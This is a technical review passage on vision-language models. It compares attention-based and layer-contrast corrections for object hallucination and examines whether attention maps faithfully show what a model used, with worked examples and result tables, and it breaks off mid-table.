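Contrastive attention and similar methods revise an attention map, and some then use it to crop the image for a second pass. Other training-free methods make corrections as the model generates each word. Some change the attention weights in chosen layers, as Visual Attention Redistribution does for sinks. Others change only the logits, the scores used to choose the next word. This can change the word, but the artefacts remain in its attention map.

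Both kinds aim mainly to reduce hallucination, in which the text mentions things the image does not show. POPE, one of the two dominant benchmarks for this work, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. It picks absent objects at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear with those in the image ("adversarial").

CHAIR compares a model's captions with the objects people have labelled in each photograph. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is the percentage of all mentioned objects that are absent. A model can lower both by naming fewer objects, so the scores are more informative alongside recall, the percentage of objects present that the captions mention.

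### Cross-Layer Visual Anchors

Yang and colleagues designed Cross-Layer Visual Anchors (CLVA) to counter the drift they had measured, in which late attention maps return to the pattern of layer 1. The method builds two masks over the visual tokens, a positive one from the image-sensitive heads of a middle layer (layer 14 of 32) and a negative one from the insensitive heads of layer 1.

To build each mask, CLVA averages the maps of the chosen heads and marks every patch more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the late layers, it then multiplies the attention from each text token *i* to each visual token *j*:

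$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = A_{i,j}\left(1 + \alpha Z^{+}_j - \beta Z^{-}_j\right), \qquad \alpha = 14,\ \beta = 0.9$$

The positive mask *Z*<sup>+</sup> and the negative mask *Z*<sup>−</sup> are 1 for the patches they mark and 0 for the rest. CLVA multiplies the weight of each patch in the positive mask by 15 and the weight of each patch in the negative mask by 0.1. It then divides the row by its new total so that the weights sum to one again.

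The next table applies this to an invented row from a late layer, where text usually gets most of the attention. The last column uses only the negative mask.

| Tokens | Before | Factor | After | Negative mask only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and question | 90% | 1 | 71.8% | 92.5% |
| Patches in the positive mask | 2% | 15 | 23.9% | 2.1% |
| Patches in the negative mask | 3% | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
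| Other patches | 5% | 1 | 4.0% | 5.1% |

The image's share of attention rises from 10 to 28 per cent, and the text loses a fifth of its weight even though it isn't masked. Yang and colleagues consider this a second benefit because it weakens the language prior, the model's tendency to write what usually follows in text regardless of the image.

The masks can also mark the wrong patches. If a patch is in both masks, CLVA multiplies its attention weight by 14.1, so the positive mask overrides the negative one. Sinks with massive activations are a particular risk in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They form after the first layer's attention step, so the negative mask should miss them. If the sensitive heads of layer 14 attend to such a sink, CLVA multiplies its attention weight by 15.

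A strong sink can exclude the target from the positive mask. Suppose one sink holds 30 per cent of a map, ten target patches hold 2 per cent each and the other 565 patches share the rest equally. The sink raises the standard deviation so much that the target patches are only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the mask contains only the sink.

### What CLVA gains

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLVA raised average POPE accuracy from 84.8 to 86.0 per cent. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 53.0 to 48.0 and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 15.2 to 12.7, while recall rose from 76.7 to 80.2, so the captions did not improve by leaving objects out. The time per question rose only from 0.155 to 0.157 seconds.

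InstructBLIP gained more on POPE, from 77.0 to 82.5 per cent, but this is little evidence about late layers, because Yang and colleagues apply the masks inside the connector, before the language model runs, when a model uses a connector to compress the image. The first Qwen-VL also has such a connector, so LLaVA-1.5 is the only one of their three models that provides a clear test of the late-layer correction.

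They also tested each mask separately on LLaVA-1.5. The MME column gives the total for four sets of questions on existence, number, position and colour.

| Version | MME | POPE accuracy (random, COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 515.0 | 86.76 |
| Positive mask only | 654.7 | 87.00 |
| Negative mask only | 643.7 | 87.06 |
| Both | 666.7 | 88.26 |
| Both reversed | 505.0 | 86.20 |

The version with the negative mask alone is the most informative, because any gain from it can't come from weakening the language prior. The mask moves attention away from the image and mostly to the text, as the last column of the worked example shows. On POPE, however, the gain is 0.3 points, or nine of 3,000 questions.

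The MME gain looks far larger, but the uncorrected score is suspiciously low. Other papers report scores between 559 and 643 for the same model. Against a baseline of 643, the full method would gain only about 23 points instead of 152.

### Amplifying the middle layers

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, intervene in earlier layers without trying to tell good patches from bad ones. They multiplied attention weights by their gradients in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that the flow from image to question mattered most in layers 8 to 15, where the image received much less attention than the system prompt or the question. Their method therefore multiplies the pre-softmax scores of visual tokens by 1.15 and those of the system prompt by 0.9, but only in the half of each layer's heads that attend most to the image.

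The correction multiplies each score by 1.15, which sharpens the existing attention pattern, including any sinks, because a patch's weight grows exponentially with its score. A score of 8 rises to 9.2, which multiplies the patch's weight by *e*<sup>1.2</sup>, or 3.3, before the weights are rescaled. A patch with a score of 2 gains a factor of only 1.3, and one with a score of −2 loses a quarter of its weight.

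*ClearSight* raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 82.6 to 84.7 per cent, averaged over the three POPE settings. When Yang and colleagues ran it themselves, it again reached 84.7, but their uncorrected model had already scored 84.8, so the whole gain depends on the baseline. In their test, it did improve CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, from 53.0 to 50.0. CLVA gained five points on the same measure, but *ClearSight* gained its three without any mask to separate evidence from noise.

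### Contrasting the outputs of two layers

The second family of corrections began with text-only models. DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2023, applies the model's output step to an earlier layer as well as the last one. This gives two sets of probabilities for the next word *x*, and DoLa scores the word by their log ratio:

$$F(x) = \log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(x)}{p_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

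DoLa assumes that facts enter the prediction in later layers, so it favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the final one. For each generated word, it picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer. It considers only words that are reasonably probable at the final layer, because a very unlikely word could otherwise get the highest score if it was even less likely at the earlier layer.

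Up to a constant shared by all words, the log ratio equals the difference between the two layers' logits. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, gives a more general form:

$$z' = (1+c)\,z - c\,z^{-}$$

Here *z* is the normal logits, *z*<sup>−</sup> the reference logits and *c* the strength of the correction. In visual contrastive decoding, the reference comes from a distorted copy of the image, which requires running the model a second time. A reference from an earlier layer comes from the same run as the normal logits.

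Suppose an earlier layer gives logits of 2.5 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no", and the final layer gives 2.0 and 1.5. The lead of "yes" shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 between the two layers. The general form reduces it further, to 0.5 − *c*, so the answer changes to "no" only if *c* exceeds 0.5. If the lead had grown between the layers, the same subtraction would have increased it further. The correction therefore favours whichever answer gained on the other between the two layers, whether or not that answer is correct.

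In *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong*, Song and colleagues contrast the last layer's logits with those of the layer whose attention map differs most from the last layer's, although their formula for choosing that layer compares neighbouring layers instead. They also weaken heads with low attention scores by multiplying those heads' contributions to the logits by 0.9.

LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 55.5 per cent over six benchmarks without correction, 56.9 with the layer contrast and 57.7 with both steps. DoLa reached 55.9, so using attention to choose the layer added about one point. When Song and colleagues fixed the earlier layer in advance, accuracy tended to fall as they moved it from layer 1 towards layer 30. Some fixed layers beat the automatic choice on individual benchmarks. Song and colleagues did not test the method on POPE or CHAIR.

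### Choosing layers by the amount or the pattern of attention

In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu and colleagues use two intermediate layers for every word. The "spotlight" is the layer that gives the image the most attention in total, usually between layers 20 and 26 in LLaVA-1.5. The "shadow" is the layer before it that gives the image the least, usually among the first eight. The new logits are

$$z' = 1.2\left(z_{\text{final}} + 0.8\,z_{\text{spotlight}}\right) - 0.2\,z_{\text{shadow}}$$

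A filter again limits the choice to probable words, which for POPE means those with at least 90 per cent of the top word's probability. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, the method can reverse an answer only when that answer's original probability was below about 53 per cent, so its gains on POPE must come from near ties.

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, argue that the total amount of attention is a poor guide, since a model can attend strongly to the image while settling on a wrong answer. Their method, LaSCD, looks at the fine structure of each head's map. It applies a Laplacian filter, which in its common form adds up the weights of a patch's four neighbours and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. The layer's "energy" is the length of the filtered map, averaged over heads:

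$$E = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\|\Delta * A^{(h)}\right\|$$

where *H* is the number of heads and Δ∗ stands for the filter. A single patch with 10 per cent of the attention on a dark background has an energy of 0.45. The same attention spread over a block of four patches has an energy of 0.12. Cao and colleagues take high energy as a sign of scattered, unreliable attention. They subtract the logits of the layer with the highest energy, using *c* = 0.1, and in some tests add those of the layer with the lowest.

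An isolated sink has this high-energy shape, so the rule may only find the layer where sinks are strongest. Energy also depends on the total attention a layer gives the image, and doubles if that total doubles while the pattern stays the same. Cao and colleagues' proof that scattered attention has higher energy assumes a fixed total, but the total varies across real layers.

Their evidence that the low-energy layer "recovers" the truth is also weaker than it looks. On MME questions the model had answered wrongly, that layer gave the right answer 43 per cent of the time, against 7.7 per cent for the layer with the most attention to the image. But these are yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would correct about half of the wrong answers.

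It is also unclear why the subtraction should help. In the paper's main example, the model wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether a cricket bat lies under the batter's body, and the probability of "yes" keeps rising after the high-energy layer. If its lead over "no" also rises, subtracting that layer strengthens the mistake.

### Comparing the gains

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after each correction, as reported by the paper that proposed it.

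| Method | POPE accuracy | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClearSight* | 82.6 → 84.7 | – | – | – |
| CLVA | 84.8 → 86.0 | 53.0 → 48.0 | 15.2 → 12.7 | 76.7 → 80.2 |
| *Spotlight and Shadow* | 81.4 → 85.1 | 49.6 → 35.9 | 14.4 → 11.3 | – |
| LaSCD | 79.8 → 87.2 | 50.0 → 40.6 | 15.4 → 11.8 | 77.1 → 77.6 |

The largest gain on POPE came from the method with the lowest uncorrected score, and the smallest came from the method with the highest. The uncorrected scores differ by 5.0 points and the corrected ones by 2.4. One possible cause is how the model picks its words. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.8 per cent when it drew words at random according to their probabilities and 86.8 when it always took the most probable one, a difference larger than CLVA's average gain.

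The baseline CHAIR scores are more similar. LaSCD lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> by 9.4 points while recall and caption length stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the captions contained fewer invented objects. *Spotlight and Shadow* has the largest drop, 13.7 points, but Wu and colleagues report no recall for it, so its captions may also have named fewer real objects. In their comparison, DoLa lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> only from 49.6 to 47.1.

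### Late noise or the language prior

CLVA helps by removing noise in late layers, as expected if that noise causes hallucinations. But the methods rest on incompatible explanations of which layers are at fault. Yang and colleagues attribute hallucinations to late attention, while Song and colleagues trust late attention and attribute them to the early layers. Both report better scores, so better scores can't show which explanation is right.

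Still, both methods subtract a shallow layer, as does *Spotlight and Shadow*. In its ablation, the subtraction helped much more than the spotlight. Subtracting the shallow layer without adding the spotlight lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 49.6 to 38.1, while adding the spotlight without subtracting the shallow layer lowered it only to 48.9. In LLaVA-NeXT, the spotlight alone made the score slightly worse, raising it from 32.8 to 33.6.

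Wu and colleagues interpret the shallow layer's output as the language prior because the model has hardly used the image by then. If they are right, most of their gain on captions comes from making the model less likely to write the usual words, and little comes from recovering visual evidence lost in the late layers.

In LaSCD, by contrast, adding the low-energy layer lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> by 6.6 points, while subtracting the high-energy layer lowered it by only 3.0. Adding the low-energy layer also reduced recall from 77.1 to 75.3. These results don't contradict the importance of the shallow layers, because LaSCD chooses among layers 8 to 29 and so never subtracts the earliest ones.

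The prior also keeps sentences coherent, so weakening it can make the output worse. When Yin and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding on NoCaps, which scores captions by their similarity to human ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 78.7 to 65.7. Their own method scored 78.8. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) points out that contrastive methods assume the subtraction removes the cause of hallucination, when it may only reshape the output. The paper examines contrasts between images, prompts and sets of tokens, but the same doubt applies to contrasts between layers.

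For CLVA, a control could separate the two explanations by giving random patches the extra attention that the positive mask now gives to selected ones, with the factor adjusted so that the text loses the same amount of weight. If hallucinations fell just as much, the benefit would come from shifting attention away from the text, not from the choice of patches. Yang and colleagues' reversed version doesn't test this, because it takes attention away from the patches that are probably relevant.

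## Tests of whether attention shows what the model used

A correction can raise a model's score without making its attention map more faithful, so faithfulness must be tested separately. Researchers first debated such tests for text models, and much of that debate also applies to images.

### The dispute over text models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. These networks give each word an attention weight, and many people had treated the weights as reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. They could also often find very different weights that produced almost the same prediction. If a network classifies a review as positive whether its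 weights favour "delightful" or "the", a map that highlights "delightful" doesn't establish why it made that prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one text at a time and inserted them into a finished network. A network normally learns its attention together with its other parameters, so the existence of alternative weights doesn't show that training would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. When used to guide a simpler network, the new weights worked less well than the original ones. The paper also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so a second attention map doesn't refute the first.

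Zhang, Martin and colleagues obtained a result close to Jain and Wallace's second one by editing the keys of the visual sinks in Qwen3-VL-4B. The largest share of attention on any one visual token fell from 24 to 5 per cent, and the visual token with the most attention was often now on the object. The edited model still agreed with the original in 98 per cent of cases. Very different attention maps can therefore accompany the same answer, here because the sinks contributed little to it.

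### Pointing and deletion in *AnswerMap*

*AnswerMap* tests heat maps in two ways. In the pointing test, the model gives the coordinates of something described by a phrase. The score is the AUC, the probability that the map ranks the cell at that point above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. In the deletion test, *AnswerMap* reduces each map to an 8 by 8 grid and paints grey the parts of the image under the eight highest cells, which cover 12.5 per cent of it. It then repeats a question that the model had answered correctly to check whether the answer changes.

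The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Occlusion covers one cell at a time and records the effect on the output. Gradient-based relevancy multiplies attention weights by gradients and combines the layers.

| Map | Pointing AUC (RefCOCOg) | Answers changed (TextVQA) | Answers changed (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*'s own method | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
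| Gradient-based relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did badly, but on TextVQA the regions it highlighted affected the answer more than twice as often as random ones. On GQA they did no better than random. Regions chosen by gradient-based relevancy, which starts from the same attention weights, changed about twice as many TextVQA answers as those chosen by attention. The weights therefore contain useful information, but estimating how each weight affects the output makes it easier to recover. When relevancy used only the last layer, its pointing score fell from 0.656 to 0.420, which fits the evidence that late layers take little information from the image.

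The comparison is limited because the researchers were testing their own method, which asks whether each band of the image contains the thing in question. The pointing prompt asks where that thing is, so the two outputs should agree more readily than an attention map and a point. Success in the deletion test also doesn't show that a map reflects the original computation, since a person who drew a box around the right words in a photograph would probably score well too.

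Their method's advantage over occlusion also nearly disappeared in the deletion test on other models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, their method changed 51.1 per cent of answers and occlusion changed 50.3 per cent. On InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 50.4 and 50.0 per cent.

Attention didn't do equally poorly on every model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it reached a pointing score of 0.634, well above chance, though the rival method scored 0.823. *AnswerMap* reports deletion results for attention only on Qwen3-VL-4B, so its conclusion that attention fails the deletion test is based on one model.

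Which layer is best depends on the measure. The researchers chose layer 15 for Qwen3-VL-4B, although the last layer had a higher AUC. Layer 15 had a higher correlation between the map's average position and the model's point (0.22 against −0.04).

They also tried a version of the localisation-heads method that picks heads separately for each image, and it did no better than noise. Kang and colleagues had already found that picking heads this way works poorly, and their published method uses the same heads for every image, so this result is only weak evidence about that method.

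### Can sinks explain the low scores?

*AnswerMap* attributes attention's low scores to sinks, but its comparison includes no sink-corrected map. Sinks could easily distort the deletion test. If an image has four sinks in different parts of the grid, they can take up four of the eight deleted cells, leaving only four for the relevant region. The results from the key edit suggest that a sink-corrected map might score better.

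Sinks are less likely to explain the low AUC, because a few of them can barely lower it, however bright they are. They can lower another score in *AnswerMap* much more, the number of standard deviations by which the map's value at the model's point exceeds the mean.

Suppose an image has 500 visual tokens, and four of them are sinks that together receive 75 per cent of the attention to the image. The target token receives three times as much attention as each of the other 495, so only the sinks outrank it. Its score would still be −0.03, because the sinks raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

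An AUC of 0.38 means that many ordinary tokens also outrank the target. Excess attention to the edges of the image could cause this. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found, across 1,800 image-question pairs, that attention was disproportionately high along the border in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and two other models. The objects people ask about tend to be nearer the middle. In *AnswerMap*'s sample from RefCOCOg, the centre of the image fell inside the correct box 40.5 per cent of the time, against 24.8 per cent for a random point.

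This explanation is uncertain. The border result is a share of total attention, so a few strong sinks at the edge could also produce it. Qwen3-VL-8B also has the border preference, but one of its layers scored above chance in the pointing test.

The model's outputs may locate things better than its average attention map does. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen and Gemma models with the eye movements of people searching a scene. Maps built from decoder attention matched the human data less well than the locations the models gave in their answers did. This comparison tests plausibility (agreement with people) rather than what the model used, but the pattern is similar.

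### Sharp maps and correct answers

People may trust an answer more if its attention map is sharply focused. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether this trust is justified, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, kept the patches with the top 30 per cent of the attention, and counted the separate clusters these patches formed.

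Across 3,090 examples, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct (95 per cent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036), so any linear relationship in the pooled data must be very weak. The entropy of the attention within the image had a correlation of −0.012 with correctness.

Yet masking the 30 per cent of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 11.3 points in PaliGemma-3B. These results are compatible because a model can need the attended patches to answer correctly even if its attention is no more concentrated than when it answers wrongly.

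Suppose a model answers 200 questions, half with a focused map and half with a scattered one:

| Map | Questions | Correct before masking | Correct after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Scattered | 100 | 70 | 60 |

Masking lowers accuracy by ten points, but the correlation between focus and correctness is zero both before and after it.

The model can also make a mistake after attending to the right region. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the attention map highlights the correct region but the text gives the wrong attribute. Mann and colleagues found that feed-forward networks, which move no information between tokens, supplied 82 per cent of the update at layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the layer they identify as the peak of visual integration. An error in the feed-forward update would not show up in that layer's attention map.

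Sharpness also does not depend on where the attention falls. If one sink holds more than 30 per cent of the attention within the image, the method of Mann and colleagues finds a single cluster and treats the map as perfectly focused, even if the sink is in an empty corner.

Attention carries some information about correctness. A classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance, while one that used a single hidden state reached 0.956. The information about correctness in attention is therefore too complex to read from the sharpness of a heat map.

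The masking result needs to be compared with random masking before it can count as strong evidence for the map. Mann and colleagues compare accuracy on masked and unmasked images, but removing 30 per cent of the patches at random would also lower accuracy somewhat. Only the difference between the two kinds of masking would measure how well attention identified the important patches.

### Faithfulness that varies with the question

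Song, Wang and colleagues argue in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) that an average score can hide that the attention map is faithful for some questions but not others. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary, they found that faithfulness depends on the input and that often no single attended region is necessary.

Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*. They combined the attention from each answer token across all heads and layers while models answered questions about charts and other data graphics. They report that a deletion test supports the faithfulness of the resulting maps.

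This need not contradict the poor result for attention rollout. Rollout also combines layers, but it multiplies their attention matrices to estimate indirect influence. Charts also differ from photographs, because the evidence for a question about one bar is mostly in that bar and its labels, and much of the rest may be blank. An attention map could beat random regions on a chart just by avoiding the blank areas.

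Training can also make attention a better guide to what the model used. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trained a model with a component that selects regions of the image. Masking the regions this component attended to reduced accuracy on V\* from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7. This shows that an attention map can pass a deletion test by a wide margin, but it isn't evidence for attention maps from ordinary models.

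Attention may also help identify which words in an answer depend on the image, even when it does not reliably show which patches they depend on. *VAttnPO* (2026) ranked the tokens of generated answers by their attention to relevant patches at layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B. High-ranked and low-ranked tokens responded differently to an intervention, even when their average positions in the answer matched.

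### When the same evidence appears twice

A deletion test assumes that the model's answer will change if a region it used is removed, but the answer may stay the same when the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a shop's name appears on both its awning and its door, and the model reads it from the awning. If someone covers the awning, the model can read the name from the door and give the same answer. The test then counts an attention map that highlighted the awning as wrong, even though the map correctly showed what the model had used.

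Deleting several regions together helps only if the map marks both copies of the evidence. A scattered map that happens to cover the awning and the door could score higher than a precise map that shows only the awning. This is a problem with the idea of faithfulness as well as with the test, because the model used the awning in its original computation but its answer did not depend on the awning alone.

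A model's attention heads can be redundant too. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a task in which a model reads text from one of several regions in an image. The researchers copied the queries of 32 heads from one run into another, and in 74.0 per cent of cases the answer changed to the one those queries pointed to. Copying the queries of 32 random heads never had this effect. But when the researchers blocked the original 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still gave its original answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, so it rarely needed those heads to produce the answer.

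Other heads may be harder to replace. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identified 20 heads that retrieve visual information and switched them off. In its examples, attention to the described object largely disappeared and the model drew the object's box in the wrong place, though a few images can't show how often this happens. The localisation heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B have not yet had this kind of test.

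An insertion test addresses redundancy by restoring regions instead of removing them. It starts with an image that has lost its content, restores the regions a map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the model recovers its answer. The awning would pass because it is enough to reveal the shop's name. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) ran both kinds of test on LLaVA-1.5. Attention from the last layers did better at insertion than a gradient-based map from the image encoder, but the test used only eight samples.

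### Edited images that look unnatural

Removing part of an image means putting something else in its place. *A matter of attitude* (2023) makes this point about image classifiers and notes that the replacement introduces an unknown bias. For example, a grey square may hide a word, but it also adds an object that the model may never have seen in an ordinary photograph.

*AnswerMap* partly addresses this by repeating its TextVQA test with blur instead of a grey fill. The switch made little difference, raising the share of changed answers from 18.8 to 19.3 per cent for attention and from 53.4 to 54.0 per cent for the paper's own method.

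The researchers also removed the whole image and classed a question as not needing it if the model's answer stayed the same. Strangely, removing only the region selected by *AnswerMap* still changed 22.0 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to these questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for random regions.

One possible explanation is that a partly covered image misleads the model more than no image does. With no image, the model may answer with a common brand and be right, but if the image shows a bottle with a grey patch over the label, it may read other text on the bottle and answer incorrectly. The region affects the answer in this case, but the test can't show that the model used it the same way before the deletion.

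Whether deleting a region changes the answer also depends on how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Deleting a random region changed Qwen3-VL-4B's "yes" in 11.2 per cent of cases when it had wrongly claimed that an object was present, compared with 1.4 per cent when the claim was correct. A comparison between maps is therefore fair only if it uses the same questions.

### Answers that survive a change to the relevant region

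A model may also answer correctly without needing the region that a question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured how often this happens in six models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The method locates the object named in the question, blurs it, and compares the model's probabilities for its next token before and after:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{blur}}(y)}$$

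Here *p*(*y*) is the original probability of token *y*, and *p*<sub>blur</sub>(*y*) is its probability after the blur. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

Zhang calls a sample insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. Across the six models and three benchmarks, 40 to 97 per cent of samples were insensitive. Even a map that marked the right object perfectly could therefore fail a deletion test on many of these questions, at least if the test used blur.

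Under this threshold, a sample can count as insensitive even if the model becomes noticeably less certain. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 90 to 80 per cent and that of "no" rises by the same amount, the VSI is only 0.037.

An answer that hardly changes when the image is blurred also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. In a test with 200 samples on Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left 41.5 per cent of samples below the sensitivity threshold, while blurring the whole image left only 6.0 per cent. At least 35.5 per cent of the samples reacted to blurring the whole image but hardly to blurring the region. The surroundings may have supplied enough evidence, or the blurred object may still have been recognisable. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence survives the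 blur.

Zhang argues that the image encoder encodes the change but the language model does not use it. On 83 insensitive samples, probes on the encoders distinguished blurred from clear images with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, while the most likely next token changed in 2 to 11 per cent of cases. Subtracting the second figure from the first exaggerates the gap, because a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time. Detecting blur is also easier than detecting the loss of a detail needed for the answer.

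The same samples tended to be insensitive in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, so insensitivity depends partly on the question and the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) similarly found that models needed some visual information, but often not much. Seven models fell to near chance on three benchmarks without an image, but they lost surprisingly little accuracy under heavy masking or noise.

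*AnswerMap* can reduce this problem by counting only questions whose answers depended on the image. On those questions, deleting what its own map marked changed 57.4 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers, compared with 53.4 per cent across all questions. The other 42.6 per cent include cases where the image held redundant evidence and cases where the map was wrong, and the deletion rate can't separate the two.

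### Influential tokens outside the object

Causal tracing intervenes on the model's internal vectors instead of judging a patch by what its pixels show. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used it to test whether the most influential visual tokens lie on the object a phrase describes. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. They ran the clear image, then a corrupted copy, and finally the corrupted copy with one token's vector restored from the clear run. The token's influence is

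$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clear}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *s* is the matching score. If corruption lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token raises it to 0.27, the token's influence is 0.7.

Across 100 samples, a token's influence correlated only weakly (0.062) with the overlap between its patch and the object's box. In six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the average correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. Several highly influential tokens in CLIP did not overlap the object.

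The correlation probably understates how often influential tokens lie on the object. The overlap measure divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box as large as 20 patches scores only 0.05. S and colleagues give an example of a token with an influence of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but its patch could lie entirely inside the object's box. Simply comparing tokens inside the box with those outside it would avoid this problem.

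The tokens with no overlap are better evidence. Like the high-norm tokens in image encoders, they may contain information about the object even though they lie outside it.

If an attention map highlights a token that holds information from elsewhere in the photograph, covering that token's patch can't test the map, because the encoder can store the same information in another token. The map may correctly show which token the model used but mislead readers about which part of the photograph mattered.

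## What the corrections do to the explanation

It is still an open question whether a corrected attention map is more faithful than the raw one. No published study appears to have run a deletion test on raw and corrected attention maps from the same multimodal model.

The table shows what kinds of evidence the main papers rely on instead.

| Correction | Task accuracy | Overlap with a labelled object | Deletion test of the map |
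|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time registers | Yes | Yes, for encoders on their own | – |
| Visual Attention Redistribution | Yes | – | – |
| Contrastive attention | Yes | – | – |
| ViCrop | Yes | Yes | – |
| CARVE | Yes | – | – |
| Cross-Layer Visual Anchors | Yes | – | – |
| Token Activation Map | – | Yes | By others, corrected map only |
| Editing the sinks' keys | Yes | Yes | – |

The exception is Token Activation Map, which *AnswerMap* evaluated with a deletion test on Qwen3-VL-4B. *AnswerMap* did not test the map without the subtraction and the filter, so the result can't show what the correction contributed.

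Token pruning provides the closest evidence to the missing comparison between corrected and uncorrected attention maps. Correcting FastV's ranking for position and padding improved its scores, which resembles an insertion test result in favour of the corrected map. But the ranking came from an early layer, and the scores measured how many answers were correct, not how many stayed the same after pruning.

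*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes a more suitable measurement. For object words in captions from models such as Qwen2-VL-2B, it removes the 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the image that the attribution map ranks highest and records how far the word's log-probability falls. It also adds the same regions to a baseline image and records how far the log-probability rises. Making these measurements with a map before and after correction would answer the question.

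### Raw and cleaned maps of the same model

Zhang, Martin and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far by editing the keys of visual sinks and drawing maps before and after. The table gives their results on V\*. The last column measures how much the probabilities for the first answer token changed, where 0 means no change.

| Model | Brightest token on the object | Same answer after the edit | Change in probabilities |
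|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 47% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 → 41% | 98% | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 → 23% | 81% | 0.039 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0 → 72% | 94% | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 → 16% | 97% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1 → 0% | 85% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0 → 0% | 78% | 0.132 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the correction made the map much more plausible but barely changed the output. This partly supports the claim that the cleaned map is also more faithful. The raw map showed the sinks as the most important parts of the image, but the models gave nearly the same answers without that attention, so the regions missing from the cleaned map mattered little.

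The edit barely changed the attention on the object, which stands out only because the sinks are no longer brighter. The corrected map therefore doesn't show that the models used the tokens that are now brightest. If the answer didn't depend on the object before the edit, cleaning the map doesn't make it depend on the object.

### Gains in accuracy without a better map

Most of the evidence in the first table is task accuracy, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the map. *AnswerMap* shows this with a random-crop control, which many cropping studies lack. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 500 TextVQA questions under three conditions: with the image alone, with the image plus a crop of the region the map ranked highest, and with the image plus a random crop. The map came from *AnswerMap*'s own method, not from attention.

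| Added crop | Accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | – | – |
| Region from the map | 92.4% | 50% | 4% |
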